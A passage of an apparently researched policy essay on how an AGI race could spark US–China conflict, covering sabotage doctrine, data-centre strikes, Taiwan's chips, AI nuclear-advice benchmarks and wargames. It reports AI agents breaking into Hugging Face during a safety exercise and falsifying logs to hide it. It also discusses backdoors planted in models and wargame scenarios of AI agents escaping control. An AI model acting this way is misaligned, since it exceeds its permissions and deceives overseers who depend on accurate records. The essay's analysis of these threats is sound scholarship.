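2. Secretly damage data centres, for example by hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or power connections.
3. Assassinate leading AI researchers.
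4. Hit data centres and power plants with conventional missiles.
5. Use small nuclear weapons against the same targets.
6. Explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the country.

He thinks each step is much less likely than the milder ones. The same list could apply to an American attack on China, or to a Russian attack on either. Russia might have a stronger motive than China, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

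Besides interrupting a model's training, a hacker could plant a hidden flaw that made the model fail or obey an outsider. China might use such a flaw to leave the American armed forces unable to trust the model, and Delaney points out that merely claiming to have planted one could have a similar effect. Such attacks are attractive partly because victims struggle to trace them. But uncertainty about who was responsible could start a crisis by accident if engineers mistook an ordinary software fault for sabotage or a third country carried out the attack.

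A missile attack would be much harder to limit. Delaney notes that China seems unable to strike the United States with long-range missiles that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear. Washington would have to decide how to respond before the warheads landed, without knowing whether they were nuclear.

### Objections to MAIM

MAIM quickly drew responses. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by RAND, evaluated the plan in the month it appeared. In April, Peter Wildeford and Delaney published "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then examined what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. Delaney's later review draws on this debate and on a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja.

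One objection is that MAIM has no clear red line. Unlike a nuclear attack, progress towards superintelligence can be gradual, with a few more chips and slightly larger training runs each month, so China might never see a moment that justified an attack. Defenders answer that an unclear threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and it is probably more careful as a result. A country could also show where its limits are by starting with small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. This assumes that the victim will not mistake the small attacks for the start of something worse.

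Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country. The United States could move its computers underground or spread a model's training across many sites. Supporters reply that AI computing is still concentrated and relatively easy to damage. They add that building defences would take time and money, which might let China catch up.

Threatening to bomb American data centres also risks escalation. The threat is credible only if Washington believes that Beijing would risk war, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. If Washington dismissed the threat as a bluff, China would have to back down or carry out an attack it had hoped to avoid. Because AI infrastructure also supports the wider economy and the armed forces, Americans might see a limited strike as an attack on the whole country.

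Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on a close comparison with nuclear deterrence. They also write, in a passage Patell and Guest quote, that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility that states could deliberately build some trust. Their objection is fair, though the two problems they themselves identify show how hard that would be.

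Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will sabotage American AI, delaying it by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen.

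This figure is the chance that MAIM works as its supporters expect, not the chance of war. The same estimates give a chance of about 17 per cent that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome includes the dangerous escalation, but also cases in which Americans repair the damage and carry on. The estimates are one person's judgment. Raising each of the three estimates by ten points increases the chance that MAIM works to 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 15 per cent.

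The dispute leads to opposite advice about data centres. If the route to AGI depends on huge amounts of computing, RAND's study of preventive attack recommends spreading them out, protecting them and building spares, so that an attacker would gain little. MAIM, however, works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want them in remote places, without the strongest possible cyber security, so that rivals can watch and disable them without missiles. A company would be unlikely to agree to this, and weaker security would also make its models easier to steal.

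Some critics want to drop the threat of sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prioritise surviving the arrival of AGI over winning the race or slowing it.

### American plans to stop a Chinese programme

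Most scenarios in this literature involve China attacking an American project, but some American experts have considered the reverse. In his report for CNAS, Stokes warns that China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its work on robots and other embodied AI. He says Washington should then consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, and possibly preventive strikes before China has built it.

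The exercise Stokes recommends is meant to prepare for that decision. Officials would work out which buildings to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of escalation. Stokes does not recommend carrying out an attack. Armed forces routinely plan for wars they hope to avoid, and a rehearsal might convince officials that an attack would fail.

Preparing for an attack could also have the opposite effect. A military that has identified its targets and practised hitting them may expect an attack to work better and cost less, and these are two of the four variables in RAND's framework. If China learned of the plan, it would have a reason to hide its programme or move it underground, leaving the United States with worse intelligence in a crisis.

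In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack showed that a government at war may treat a commercial data centre as a military target. But it is weak evidence of how likely a preventive strike is, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

### Why an attack may be unlikely

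Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, which is the main reason to doubt that either would bomb the other's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The attacker would struggle to convince its allies, its public or even its own generals that it had acted in self-defence.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this view some support. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Both are good evidence that fear of a rival's future strength can make extreme measures seem reasonable. But the United States attacked neither country, even during the four years when it alone had the bomb. The governments that did attack nuclear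 programmes, such as Israel in Iraq in 1981 and Israel and the United States in Iran in 2025, attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons.

An attacker would also need good intelligence about where the important work was taking place and how close it was to success. It could strike too early and risk war over a threat that might never appear, or strike too late, when the rival might already have copied the finished model or used it to prepare a response. States are more likely to consider preventive attack when a rival is about to cross a clear military threshold, such as acquiring a nuclear weapon, and AGI development may have no such threshold.

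A country that trained its best model at one enormous site would be vulnerable to a single strike, while one with dozens of large data centres could move the work elsewhere. How much the extra sites would protect an AI programme depends on whether companies learn to train the strongest models across distant sites.

Leaders may also not believe in superintelligence strongly enough to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without concrete evidence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war but also makes governments less careful about losing control of AI. Perry World House argues that the military advantages of getting AGI first are easy to overstate. Policymakers who accept this would feel less pressure to rush or work in secret, and would have less reason to attack.

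These restraints could weaken quickly. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Leaders might therefore become convinced of the danger only when they had very little time to think. Delaney adds that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

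The same restraints do much less to prevent covert sabotage. States already hack each other's companies and infrastructure without starting wars, as when the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. A government that would never bomb an American or Chinese data centre might still try to corrupt the models inside it, particularly if it thought the victim would blame an accident.

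## How AI raises the stakes over Taiwan, cyberspace and nuclear forces

The belief that advanced AI will decide the contest between the United States and China could also contribute to a war that starts over something else. The two countries already disagree about Taiwan, hack each other's networks and plan for a possible nuclear war with each other. AI gives both governments more to lose in these disputes and sometimes less time to make decisions.

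### Taiwan's chips

TSMC is the main producer of the advanced chips used for AI, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026), and it still makes most of them in Taiwan. In the most quoted estimate, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association found that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2019. The share is probably somewhat lower now that TSMC has a plant in Arizona.

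Newer figures often measure something else. TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of the market for making chips to other companies' designs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure includes older chips and TSMC's plants abroad, but excludes chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. Leaders may rely on much rougher numbers. In December 2026 Trump claimed that TSMC makes nearly all the world's chips, which News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026) disputes.

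Triolo argued in The Cairo Review in 2025 that dependence on Taiwanese chips could make war more likely. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

China would probably gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip factories. They depend on foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and software, which other governments could withhold, and on thousands of skilled engineers, who might leave or refuse to work. Stopping production would be much easier, since a blockade or fighting near the plants could do it.

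Stopping Taiwan's chip production would slow American AI only gradually, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. A company that planned to double its computing power every year but lost all new supply would have half of what it had planned after one year and a quarter after two. That shortfall could matter in a race lasting several years, but it would not stop a company that was months away from AGI. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI boom, so chips are not why it wants the island, though they might affect when it acts or how much risk it accepts.

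Others argue that chips protect Taiwan, an idea often called the "silicon shield". A war would cut off chips that China and the United States both need, which gives Beijing a reason not to attack and Washington a reason to help defend the island. Chinese companies still buy many Taiwanese chips, and TSMC runs a factory in Nanjing. China was one of four governments that together gave TSMC a record $5.1 billion in subsidies in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Taipei Times report relayed by UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій*.

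American export controls weaken the restraint that dependence on TSMC places on China. TSMC can no longer freely make the best AI chips for Chinese customers, so China would lose less advanced computing than the United States if the factories stopped. It would still lose the ordinary chips that its own industries use, along with much of its foreign trade. Leaders may accept such losses when they care enough about a dispute, as in 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war despite being major trading partners.

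Washington is also trying to depend less on Taiwan for chips. Under American pressure, TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona. In September 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a trade show in Taipei that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability". The shift will take years. TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips, and the second should start mass-producing more advanced 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027.

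As chip production moves out of Taiwan, China will have less to gain by stopping the island's factories. But the United States will also have less reason to defend Taiwan, and a Chinese leader who wanted to exploit American dependence on Taiwanese chips would have to act before that dependence shrank. Taiwan's government uses its chips to win support abroad and now tells foreign partners that it will share production with them (The Straits Times, *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles*, 2026).

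Both claims about dependence are therefore partly right. Normally the restraint is probably stronger, because a war would do China enormous harm and its effect on American AI is uncertain. That could change if Beijing became convinced that the United States was a few years away from a permanent lead.

### When an accident looks like an attack

AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in a safety exercise, and they falsified logs to conceal the break-in. In a later case, Australian authorities reported that an agent from OpenAI had got into a government portal for health data. Neither event was a US–China crisis, since Hugging Face is an American company and Australia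 is an American ally.

Suppose an agent like these had entered a Shanghai hospital's network. Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to an American company and find that the intruder had covered its tracks, as a spy would. They could not tell from this evidence whether the agent had malfunctioned, an employee had misused it, or the American government had ordered an attack.

The company whose AI carried out an attack might not know either. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been Chinese and Washington had denied American involvement during those four days, the denial would have been sincere but wrong, and the later correction could have looked like a confession.

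With so little evidence, officials would fall back on what they already believed about the other country. Chinese officials might, for example, think there was an 80 per cent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Finding falsified logs would not change this estimate if they were equally likely after an accident and an attack. An American denial would change it little, because a guilty government would issue one too. But if the company quickly handed over detailed records, and was four times as likely to do so after an accident as after an attack, the estimate would fall to 50 per cent.

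In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian warns that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile intent, and that the ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that AI incidents are either accidents during research or deliberate attacks. A government might have to respond before it knew which had happened. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is meant to shorten this period of uncertainty.

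A mistaken accusation need not lead to war, because governments usually respond to hacking with indictments, sanctions or more hacking. An intrusion would be more dangerous if it caused physical harm, for example by shutting down a hospital, or if it happened during a confrontation over Taiwan. Officials already expecting an attack might then mistake a stray AI agent's intrusion for the start of it.

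### Data centres as military targets

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the incident the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

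Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported at the time that nobody outside Iran could be sure the strikes were intentional, and stray weapons were hitting other places in the Gulf. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then announced that they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

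The physical damage is therefore well established, but the evidence for the motive is mainly Iran's own account. The Guards gave that reason only for Bahrain, where the drone struck near the building. They also had an interest in presenting the damage as intended. An American military contractor said the Pentagon keeps classified work in facilities inside the United States, though contractors' data may have been affected.

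The attack did lasting damage. Amazon had divided its Emirati operation into three zones so that it could survive losing one, but the drones put two out of action, and several large banks reported disruption. The sites in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Drones may therefore be able to delay an AI project for longer than the few months some sceptics of sabotage expect. However, fighting resumed in July, which probably made repairs harder. That month the Guards also claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation.

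Iran's stated reason for the Bahrain strike could also apply in a US–China war. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude during its January raid to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Elon Musk's company xAI has agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems. The Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company.

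If the two countries fought over Taiwan, each could therefore call the other's commercial data centres military targets without mentioning AGI. But a commander might hit a data centre to disrupt the enemy's logistics for a week, and the enemy's leaders might conclude that the real aim was to destroy their AI industry and leave them permanently behind.

### Less time and less confidence in retaliation

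Military AI could make a conventional clash harder to stop. In his essay in the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian describes systems that combine intelligence from many sources and help commanders strike more quickly. If both sides used them, a local incident could escalate before commanders understood what was happening. Neither side can test this in advance, because neither will show the other its best military AI. Opposing systems will therefore probably meet for the first time in a real crisis, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

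The same article warns about the belief that AI favours whichever side strikes first. Before the First World War, many leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery gave the attacker a decisive advantage, which encouraged them to go to war quickly. The technologies actually helped defenders, and this led to four years of trench warfare. Leaders who make a similar mistake about AI may attack early in a crisis, even if waiting would be safer.

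A country deters a nuclear attack by ensuring that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability. China has about 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700, according to AI Frontiers, so China could lose fewer before its ability to retaliate was in doubt. AI can help search satellite images and other data for missile launchers and submarines that China tries to hide.

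Qi thinks this could tempt the stronger side to destroy the other's nuclear weapons first. The weaker side's leaders might face a "use it or lose it" dilemma, fearing that any weapon they do not fire soon will be destroyed. Fearon doubts that even AGI could make such a first strike reliable, but Chinese leaders could take precautions without believing that it would succeed. They might move launchers out of their bases or prepare to fire on warning of an attack. American officials could mistake these steps for preparations to attack.

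Leaders may also have less time to check whether a warning is real. Nuclear command systems traditionally allowed about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and choose a response. AI Frontiers argues that boost-glide missiles, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, could cut this to under ten minutes. These missiles can steer around sensors, and AI helps to control them in flight, though they are not much faster than older long-range missiles. Satellites should still detect the launch, so leaders would probably still have some of that time, but they might not know where the missile was heading until late.

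A few minutes can matter because people tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed some of their most dangerous options in the first days and later abandoned them. Kennedy's advisers had almost two weeks to argue, but leaders facing a missile warning would have far less time.

### Whether leaders would delegate nuclear decisions

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. An enemy might deceive the system with false data, and there is no data from a nuclear war between two countries to train it on. An American defence law for 2025 calls for a human role in nuclear decisions, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep such decisions under human control.

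The political argument is stronger than the legal one, because laws can change. Leaders usually trust their own judgement, and few would hand over the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, can authorise a nuclear launch. Armed forces also have less to gain from AI in nuclear decisions than in conventional war, because they choose most nuclear targets in advance. One study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions, though this is limited evidence because a military would have good reason to keep such a project out of published requests.

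For these reasons, a machine is unlikely to have authority to launch, but AI could still influence the person who does. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but added that governments already use AI to support decisions. AI might choose which warning signals to show an officer or summarise intelligence for a president. Leaders' judgement partly depends on what their staff tell them, and the staff may have used AI to prepare it. AI could therefore affect a leader's decision even if, as AI Frontiers argues, leaders would not follow its advice against their own judgement.

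### What AI models recommend in a crisis

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice of seven AI models available in late 2024, using 66,473 questions about escalation, intervention in other countries, cooperation and alliances. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, worked with Scale AI to write 400 foreign-policy scenarios, then inserted the names of different countries to produce the questions.

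The models differed to a statistically significant degree only on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 were more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the models had to choose between using force and not using it, those three recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. None of the seven models recommended it that often to China, Russia or India.

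A second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed country and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight American and Chinese models answered every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers across the whole study.

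Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked the same question twice could therefore receive very different advice.

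The study also included a small test of how the language of survival affects the models' advice. The researchers added two sentences, one saying that the situation threatened the country's existence and the other that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. Because the researchers added both sentences together, their separate effects are unknown.

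The country being advised mattered more. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The difference may not be bias, because some countries do rely more on nuclear threats than others.

Two of the researchers gave a more alarming account in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They wrote that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time, and they presented dangerous advice mainly as a problem with Chinese models. Their figures came from an earlier version of the nuclear study, with seven models. In the August paper, the rate was under 2 per cent for every model. The Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese,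 chose them least often, and the researchers no longer attributed the differences to the models' country of origin. The August paper is the better source because it publishes its scenarios and answers.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the simulated games in Payne's study. This seems to contradict the CSIS study, but Payne counted whole games with many turns, while the CSIS study counted single answers. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at each turn, about a third of 20-turn games would include it. Much of the remaining gap may come from how the models in Payne's games responded to each other's threats.

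The CSIS researchers tested models only in English. They have no answers from human experts for comparison, so their results cannot show that AI is more aggressive than a human adviser. They also left out common diplomatic choices, such as consulting an ally or asking for more information, and have not yet tested whether a model's advice would change what a human decision-maker does.

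## What wargames and formal models show about escalation

No country has gone to war over AI, so researchers use wargames and formal models to study how such a war might start. In a wargame, people play presidents, ministers or company heads in an invented crisis. To build a formal model, researchers write down what they think each government wants and calculate what it would then do.

A wargame can bring out options and arguments its designers had not thought of, and a formal model shows exactly which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Neither method can show how likely a war is, because a wargame cannot show how often real leaders would choose those options, and a model's conclusions are only as good as its assumptions.

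### States that fall behind in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play governments, including those of the United States and China, and the companies building the most advanced AI. They decide which research to fund and which policies to adopt, and they can make deals with or work against each other. Facilitators decide the outcomes, and the story moves towards AI powerful enough to transform society. The organisers use the game to train people who make decisions about AI and to study possible futures.

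The facilitators saw the runner-up start a conflict in "quite a few games", and Taiwan was one place where fighting broke out. International agreements also came up repeatedly, as did the difficulty of making them last.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many games involved conflict, and "quite a few" of 43 could mean eight or twenty-five. Facilitators filled in documentation forms for only 17 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory, and a game that ended in war is easier to remember than one that ended quietly in a treaty. Several of the researchers also helped to design the game, so they know it well but are not independent.

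The pattern fits the commitment problem, but it does not fit easily with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

One possible reason for the difference is that a team losing near the end of a game has little to gain from patience and will never have to govern a country at war. Real leaders may also gamble when they expect to lose, but they have to live with the result. The games are therefore good evidence that players think of attacking when they fall behind, but weak evidence that a government would attack.

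### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, each about a different crisis. In one, Cyber Surprise, players respond to a Chinese lead in AI-enabled cyber capability. Girven, writing in RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, describes the series as a way to bring structured feedback into an area of policy that is still largely speculative.

The Robot Insurgency scenario is the most informative about how a crisis could escalate by mistake. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of it, which began in spring 2025 and each had different players, in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials, including seven who had served at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group consisted entirely of officials,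 while another had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones.

Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. The players act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear a briefing, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

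In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president although nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups discussed whether China had done it, and their advice depended on the answer:

- If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
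- If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent had escaped human control, players wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agent spread.

A government could hardly do all of this at once, because mobilising forces around Taiwan would destroy the trust it needed for a joint effort against a runaway AI. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, which could be a mistake in that situation.

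The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories. All four groups now considered cooperation with China vital, and thought the two governments should set up a back channel in advance for such an emergency. If the American president had blamed China in the first week, he would by then have been preparing to fight a country whose help he needed.

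The change between turns is useful evidence because the same players saw both. Their general view of China's intentions had no time to change, but what they wanted to do changed after they learned a new fact about one attack. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that fact, because the danger grew at the same time as the players learned its cause, and either could have made them more willing to cooperate.

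Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. These steps need not threaten China. But the options they discussed for attacking the runaway AI went as far as weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Another nuclear power might easily misread the use of such weapons.

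Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and postpone judgments about the best policies until they have enough runs to identify trends. They deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI because of its potential scale, without claiming to know how it might happen, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs. Their caution is justified, because a reaction that half of all possible groups would have has a one in sixteen chance of appearing in all four runs.

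*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that beliefs about AGI affect what people are willing to do. Players' advice in the scenario depended on how much time they thought they had to respond to the development of an AGI, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its normal procedures.

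These players had the same briefing as everyone else, so the difference came from the players themselves. But they may have already been hawkish, and believed in a first-mover advantage for that reason. To separate the effect of that belief from the effect of hawkishness, RAND could tell a random half of the groups that any lead in AGI would last and the other half that rivals would soon catch up.

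### Root's models, from sabotage to cooperation

Formal models have no human players, so they avoid the problem of unrepresentative ones. In 2025 RAND published a model of the race to AGI that it called "mathematically neutral". In the model, each government decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of reaching AGI first against perceived risks, such as losing control of AGI, misuse by people who want to make weapons of mass destruction, and war between great powers. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025), a newsletter summary, describes how the United States and China could end up in a prisoner's dilemma. The model's results depend on the beliefs that someone puts in, even if the model is neutral about which government's beliefs are right.

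*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) builds a series of increasingly complex games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which both governments choose sabotage even though mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

The following illustrative numbers, which are not Root's, show what the first government gains from each outcome. The second government has the same preferences.

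| First government's choice | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 5 | 1 |

In Root's opening model, a government whose rival cooperates gets a payoff of 5 for sabotage and 3 for cooperation. If the rival sabotages, the government gets 1 for sabotage and 0 for cooperation. Sabotage is better either way, so trust makes no difference. Both governments sabotage and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. If sabotaging a cooperative rival brought less than 3, this would be a trust game, and a government confident that its rival would cooperate could do the same.

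Supporters of MAIM see the threat of sabotage as a way to keep the peace, but in Root's first game mutual sabotage leaves both countries worse off than they could have been. The two views are compatible if the alternative to sabotage is a war or a race that ends in disaster, but not if it is cooperation.

Root next adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. In the table, these could raise the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 5 to 20. Sabotage was already the better choice in a single game, so that choice doesn't change. But its advantage over cooperating with a cooperative rival grows from 2 to 17, so a government would accept much more risk and expense to betray one.

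Governments deal with each other repeatedly, and textbook game theory holds that this can make cooperation possible. Suppose each government cooperates until the other commits sabotage, and then never cooperates again. Let *d* be the value of a gain in the next round as a fraction of the same gain now. Cooperating forever brings 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Betraying the rival brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good when *d* is 0.5 or more, which is not a demanding condition.

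Root nevertheless finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse. The illustrative numbers show one way this could happen. If wonder weapons raise the gain from betrayal to 20, cooperation requires *d* to be at least 17/19, or about 0.895. Governments that value the next round at 0.9 of the current one would just meet that threshold. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance in each round that the contest ends, with nothing more for either side to gain, that value falls to 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and betrayal becomes the better choice. Repetition supports cooperation only while both sides expect the relationship to continue, and they would lose that expectation if they believed AGI would soon settle the contest.

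Cooperation in a repeated game also depends on the victim's ability to punish betrayal. A pre-emptive strike that disables the rival removes that ability. If the attacker could then expect a payoff of 3 in every later round, as under cooperation, instead of 1, it would gain from betrayal now (5 instead of 3) and lose nothing later, so no amount of patience would make cooperation the better choice. Nuclear weapons let a country punish an attacker even after a successful strike on its data centres. A model that leaves out such retaliation will make striking first look more attractive than it is.

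Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only in the last extension of his model. There he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, AI that does not do what its makers want, and the spread of dangerous systems to others. The two rivals might then share an interest in keeping the technology from spreading.

A risk that looks tolerable in any one year can become large over time. A 5 per cent annual chance of catastrophe amounts to about 40 per cent over ten years.

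Adding shared risk to the original table makes cooperation the better choice whatever the rival does. This assumes that a government that sabotages its rival also pushes ahead with its own AI, and that each government that does this causes both countries an expected loss of 3. Pushing ahead against a cooperative rival then brings 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Against a rival that is also pushing ahead, it brings 1 − 6 = −5, compared with −3 for cooperating.

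This result relies on the danger growing with each extra project. If one reckless project is enough to cause the full loss of 3, a government whose rival is pushing ahead gets −2 by joining in and −3 by holding back, so it joins in. It would still cooperate with a cooperative rival, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a trust game, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. Leaders who agree that AI is dangerous can still race if they think the rival will cause the danger anyway.

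Sabotage could also reduce the shared risk if it slowed both programmes more than competition sped them up, as supporters of MAIM could argue. Whether danger leads to cooperation or to more sabotage therefore depends on how well sabotage works in practice, which cannot be determined from a payoff table.

Root's method lets critics see where to object. Anyone who doubts wonder weapons can leave them out, and anyone who values cooperation above victory can change the numbers and get a different game. But each model, like the trust game, treats a country as a single player, whereas Intelligence Rising gives companies their own roles.

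### Players who risk nothing and a missing China

More games would make the results less dependent on chance. RAND has already done more than four runs in some cases, and its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI counts hundreds of simulations so far. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic caused by an escaped AI-designed virus. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each country playing members of a cabinet.

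More players of the same kind, however, will not show what Beijing would do. Nobody plays China in Robot Insurgency, where it appears only as a suspect and a possible partner. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a tabletop exercise set in 2027, members of two House committees played Washington while an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and on more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An agent trained on past hacking will probably hack, and the record contains little about the occasions when Chinese leaders decided against it. A second run might also go differently, because the models in CSIS's tests of crisis advice were inconsistent.

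In these exercises, a script, software or a Western player often determines China's moves in any escalation. The games can therefore show how American officials might misread China, but they provide little evidence of how Chinese officials would respond.

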